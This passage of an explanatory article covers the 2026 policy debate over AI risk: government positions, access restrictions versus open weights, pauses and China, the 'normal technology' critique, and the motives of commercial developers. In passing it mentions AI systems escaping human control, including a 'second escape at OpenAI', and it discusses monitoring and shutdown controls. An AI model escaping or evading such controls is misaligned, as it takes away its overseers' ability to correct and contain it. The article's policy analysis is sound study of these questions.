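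The US government has taken mixed positions. In early August it set up a voluntary security review of advanced models before release, though its terms were unclear, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026). After Amodei's essay, Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Associated Press reported that Trump also called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". In October he created a task force on superintelligence. In November he told Reuters that he did not mind guardrails if they did not leave the country far behind China. Bloomberg reported that he then told foreign leaders his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

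The government has acted more cautiously than these remarks suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI have delayed releases because of the government's national security concerns, and Just Security reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. Officials will evidently intervene over a particular dangerous model, even while the president opposes general rules.

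### When one remedy makes another danger worse

Restricting access to a powerful model makes misuse harder but concentrates power. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to selected partners, who used it to strengthen their defences against hackers. That kept it away from criminals, but it also let a private company choose who could defend themselves with it. Davidson and his co-authors describe sole access to superior AI as one route to a coup.

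Releasing a model's weights for anyone to download gives small companies, critics and poorer countries their own AI, but also gives it to terrorists. In July 2026 many technology companies signed a letter in favour of open models. Anthropic did not sign, and warned of cyberattacks and biological weapons, though Willison notes that it also denied ever seeking a ban. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported Amodei's call for independent evaluators but said that a "handful of entities" must not control the technology.

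Restrictions also do not last long. Just Security cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability in mid-2026, down from six to ten months in 2025. Defenders can repair a good deal of software in a few months, so it makes sense to give them early access. Protecting the public from a new pathogen takes longer, which is why the case for withholding weights is stronger for biology than for hacking.

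A pause reduces the risk of an accident if people use the time well, but it may let a less careful developer take the lead. Just Security puts the American lead over foreign models at four to six months, while other estimates have Chinese models up to a year behind. Amodei wants an extra year or two. If American companies alone slowed down, they could lose their lead well before that time was up.

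One way to gain time is to hold China back. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Amodei wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. But these measures make it harder to reach the agreement with China that his third step requires. The state newspaper China Daily called his plan an attempt to "blunt China's AI advance" and objected that a global framework without China "is not quite global", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

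China Daily also said that the two countries should cooperate on dangers neither can manage alone, and Chinese regulators have warned that AI might escape human control. So a Chinese developer in the lead may not be less careful than an American one. An American government that assumes Chinese developers are less careful will find it hard to stop racing.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists when they published *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025, reject the assumptions behind most of these proposals. Their view is close to what Amadori and colleagues call the "replacement doctrine", in which AI takes over many human tasks without ending civilisation or giving one country power over all the others.

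Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use those products well. The last stage is usually slow. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes can kill people, as in hospitals. That would give society time to adapt.

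The critics also think that people can control a capable system without first perfecting its goals. Engineers already restrict a program's access, monitor what it does and build in ways to stop it. To prevent misuse, the critics would put many defences outside the model. A model can't distinguish a salesman's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, but an email provider can block fraudulent messages whoever wrote them.

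Narayanan and Kapoor favor an approach they call resilience, in which governments would strengthen computer security and public health, require companies to report accidents, protect whistleblowers and encourage many developers to compete. These policies would help whether or not the camp is right. Restricting powerful AI to a few licensed companies would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those companies' security. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic measures against superintelligence would do more harm than good.

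Some evidence since 2025 supports the critics. The NCSC found that attackers using AI agents mostly exploited old weaknesses, which organisations already know how to fix. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI tightened its limits on access and increased monitoring, much as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Most novices in the Active Site trial failed to turn information from a chatbot into laboratory results.

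Other events count against them. AI has spread very quickly inside the AI companies themselves. A hospital may take years to approve a new system, but a company can use AI to build better AI without anyone's permission, and criminals don't need permission either. Slow adoption in the rest of the economy therefore does little to slow the developments the camp fears most. The second escape at OpenAI also suggests that ordinary engineering controls are hard to maintain, even for a company that has just had a disaster.

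The camp's main reply is that some attacks are much cheaper than any defence. Scher and colleagues give biological weapons as a possible example. They add that even where defenders eventually win, as they may in computer security, AI may be able to attack essential systems before defenders finish repairing them. This is a good reason not to rely on resilience alone, but resilience is still worth building, and most of the camp supports measures such as screening DNA orders.

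### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Many critics think attention to extinction comes at the expense of people AI is harming now. A treaty on superintelligence does nothing for a job applicant rejected by a faulty program. A June 2023 editorial in Nature urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI posed risks in the present. It also complained that such talk let company executives and technologists dominate the debate. Companies may find it convenient to discuss a distant catastrophe instead of their legal responsibility for present harm.

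Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three preregistered experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias. People were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

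This is good evidence against the idea that people who worry more about one danger must worry less about others. It does not test the critics' stronger claim about institutions, where legislatures have limited time for debate and foundations have limited money. An experiment with a few headlines also can't show the effects of years of coverage.

The camp replies that many remedies serve both causes. Outside testing, accident reports and legal liability can expose a discriminatory model as well as a dangerous one. But a limit on training runs does nothing about a biased hiring program, which may need very little computing power. Governments will sometimes have to choose between the two causes, and people will disagree about that choice until they agree on the odds of catastrophe.

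### Who gains from the warnings?

Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at the height of the 2026 warnings. Sceptics pointed out that saying a product could destroy the world makes it sound like a good investment. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes a different accusation, that regulation would protect Anthropic from competition. A large company can afford audits that would ruin a new one, and open models may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic's business.

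The article also questions how independent the evaluators would be. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the article reports that part of its funding came from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. An inspector whose income depends on the company has a reason to be lenient, so it would be better if a public body chose and paid the evaluators.

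The camp can answer that its argument is older than the companies said to profit from it. Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence long before companies sold chatbots, and the treaty he supports would forbid them to build their next products. Coxon gave up money when he resigned. A financial motive also doesn't show that a warning is false.

A company's commercial interest may explain its preferred remedies better than it explains its warnings. A company that profits from AI has a reason to describe it as powerful, but at least as strong a reason to conclude that the danger is manageable. Amodei, for example, favours rules that would let Anthropic keep building. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Amodei has to believe good management can make the risk very small, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy.
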